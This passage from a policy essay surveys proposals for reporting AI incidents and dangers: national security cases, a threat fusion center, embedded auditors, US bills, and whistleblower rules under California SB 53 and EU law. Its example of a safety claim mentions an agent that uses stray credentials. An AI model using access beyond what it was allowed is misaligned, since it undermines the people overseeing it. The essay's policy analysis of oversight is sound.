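*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers be required to report incidents even if no harm has occurred. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

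For example, the developer might argue that, in realistic conditions, the system can't help a programmer without security training find and exploit flaws. If such a programmer then did so with the system's help, the developer would have to report it, even if no one was harmed. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega took the main elements from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

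The EU's Code of Practice already has a milder version. Its signatories update the risk reports they give the AI Office if they have reason to think a report's argument no longer holds.

Ortega's trigger depends on how the developer words its claims. A vague claim is hard to weaken, so a careless developer might report less than a careful one. Taken literally, the rule could also require a report whenever a new test result made some claim slightly less certain. A numerical claim, such as "the agent uses stray credentials in fewer than 0.1% of its runs", would avoid both problems.

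Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information about people trying to misuse AI. Companies would learn about real attackers, and agencies would learn what those attackers ask the models to do. She would start with biological threats, for which no established channel exists. Present law can discourage a company from reporting, because export-control rules restrict who may receive information that could help someone build a weapon, and a developer that shares a worrying result risks a penalty.

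To make companies willing to share information, Hersman would limit their liability and bar the use of that information to punish them. Companies would not hand over logs that identify users. The center could work well for spotting patterns of misuse, but it would not be an independent source of public warnings, because most of its material would be secret and the companies it might need to warn about would help govern it. It also wouldn't have been the right place to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because Hersman wants to keep the center separate from domestic law enforcement.

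An older proposal deals more directly with access. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants. Officials would also interview employees regularly, run emergency drills and set up a unit to alert national security advisers. An on-site auditor could see a sudden change in the logs without waiting for the company to report it, but after a few years at the same company, auditors can adopt much of its outlook.

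Congress is considering something similar. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so its regulator might be slow to issue a warning that would hurt a major exporter.

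### Employees who warn on their own

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report what they think is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

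These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a worrying log while fixing something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new provisions don't mention contractors. New York's act has no section on protecting employees.

SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar job who has the authority to investigate. It does not mention journalists, customers or the public. These provisions probably would not have protected a reviewer who called the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge account, even if they had been in force, because the RCMP is not on the list and the danger was too small to count as catastrophic.

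European law goes further in that it can protect a person who goes straight to the public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, offers this protection when the reported breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The person still needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law, so the directive doesn't cover a danger that involves no breach.

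Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must tell an employee who uses it once a month how its investigation is going, and its directors and senior managers must see the reports at least once a quarter. These intervals are too long for a danger expected within days. An employee who expects such a danger could go to the Attorney General at once, but the law sets no deadline for the Attorney General to pass the warning on.
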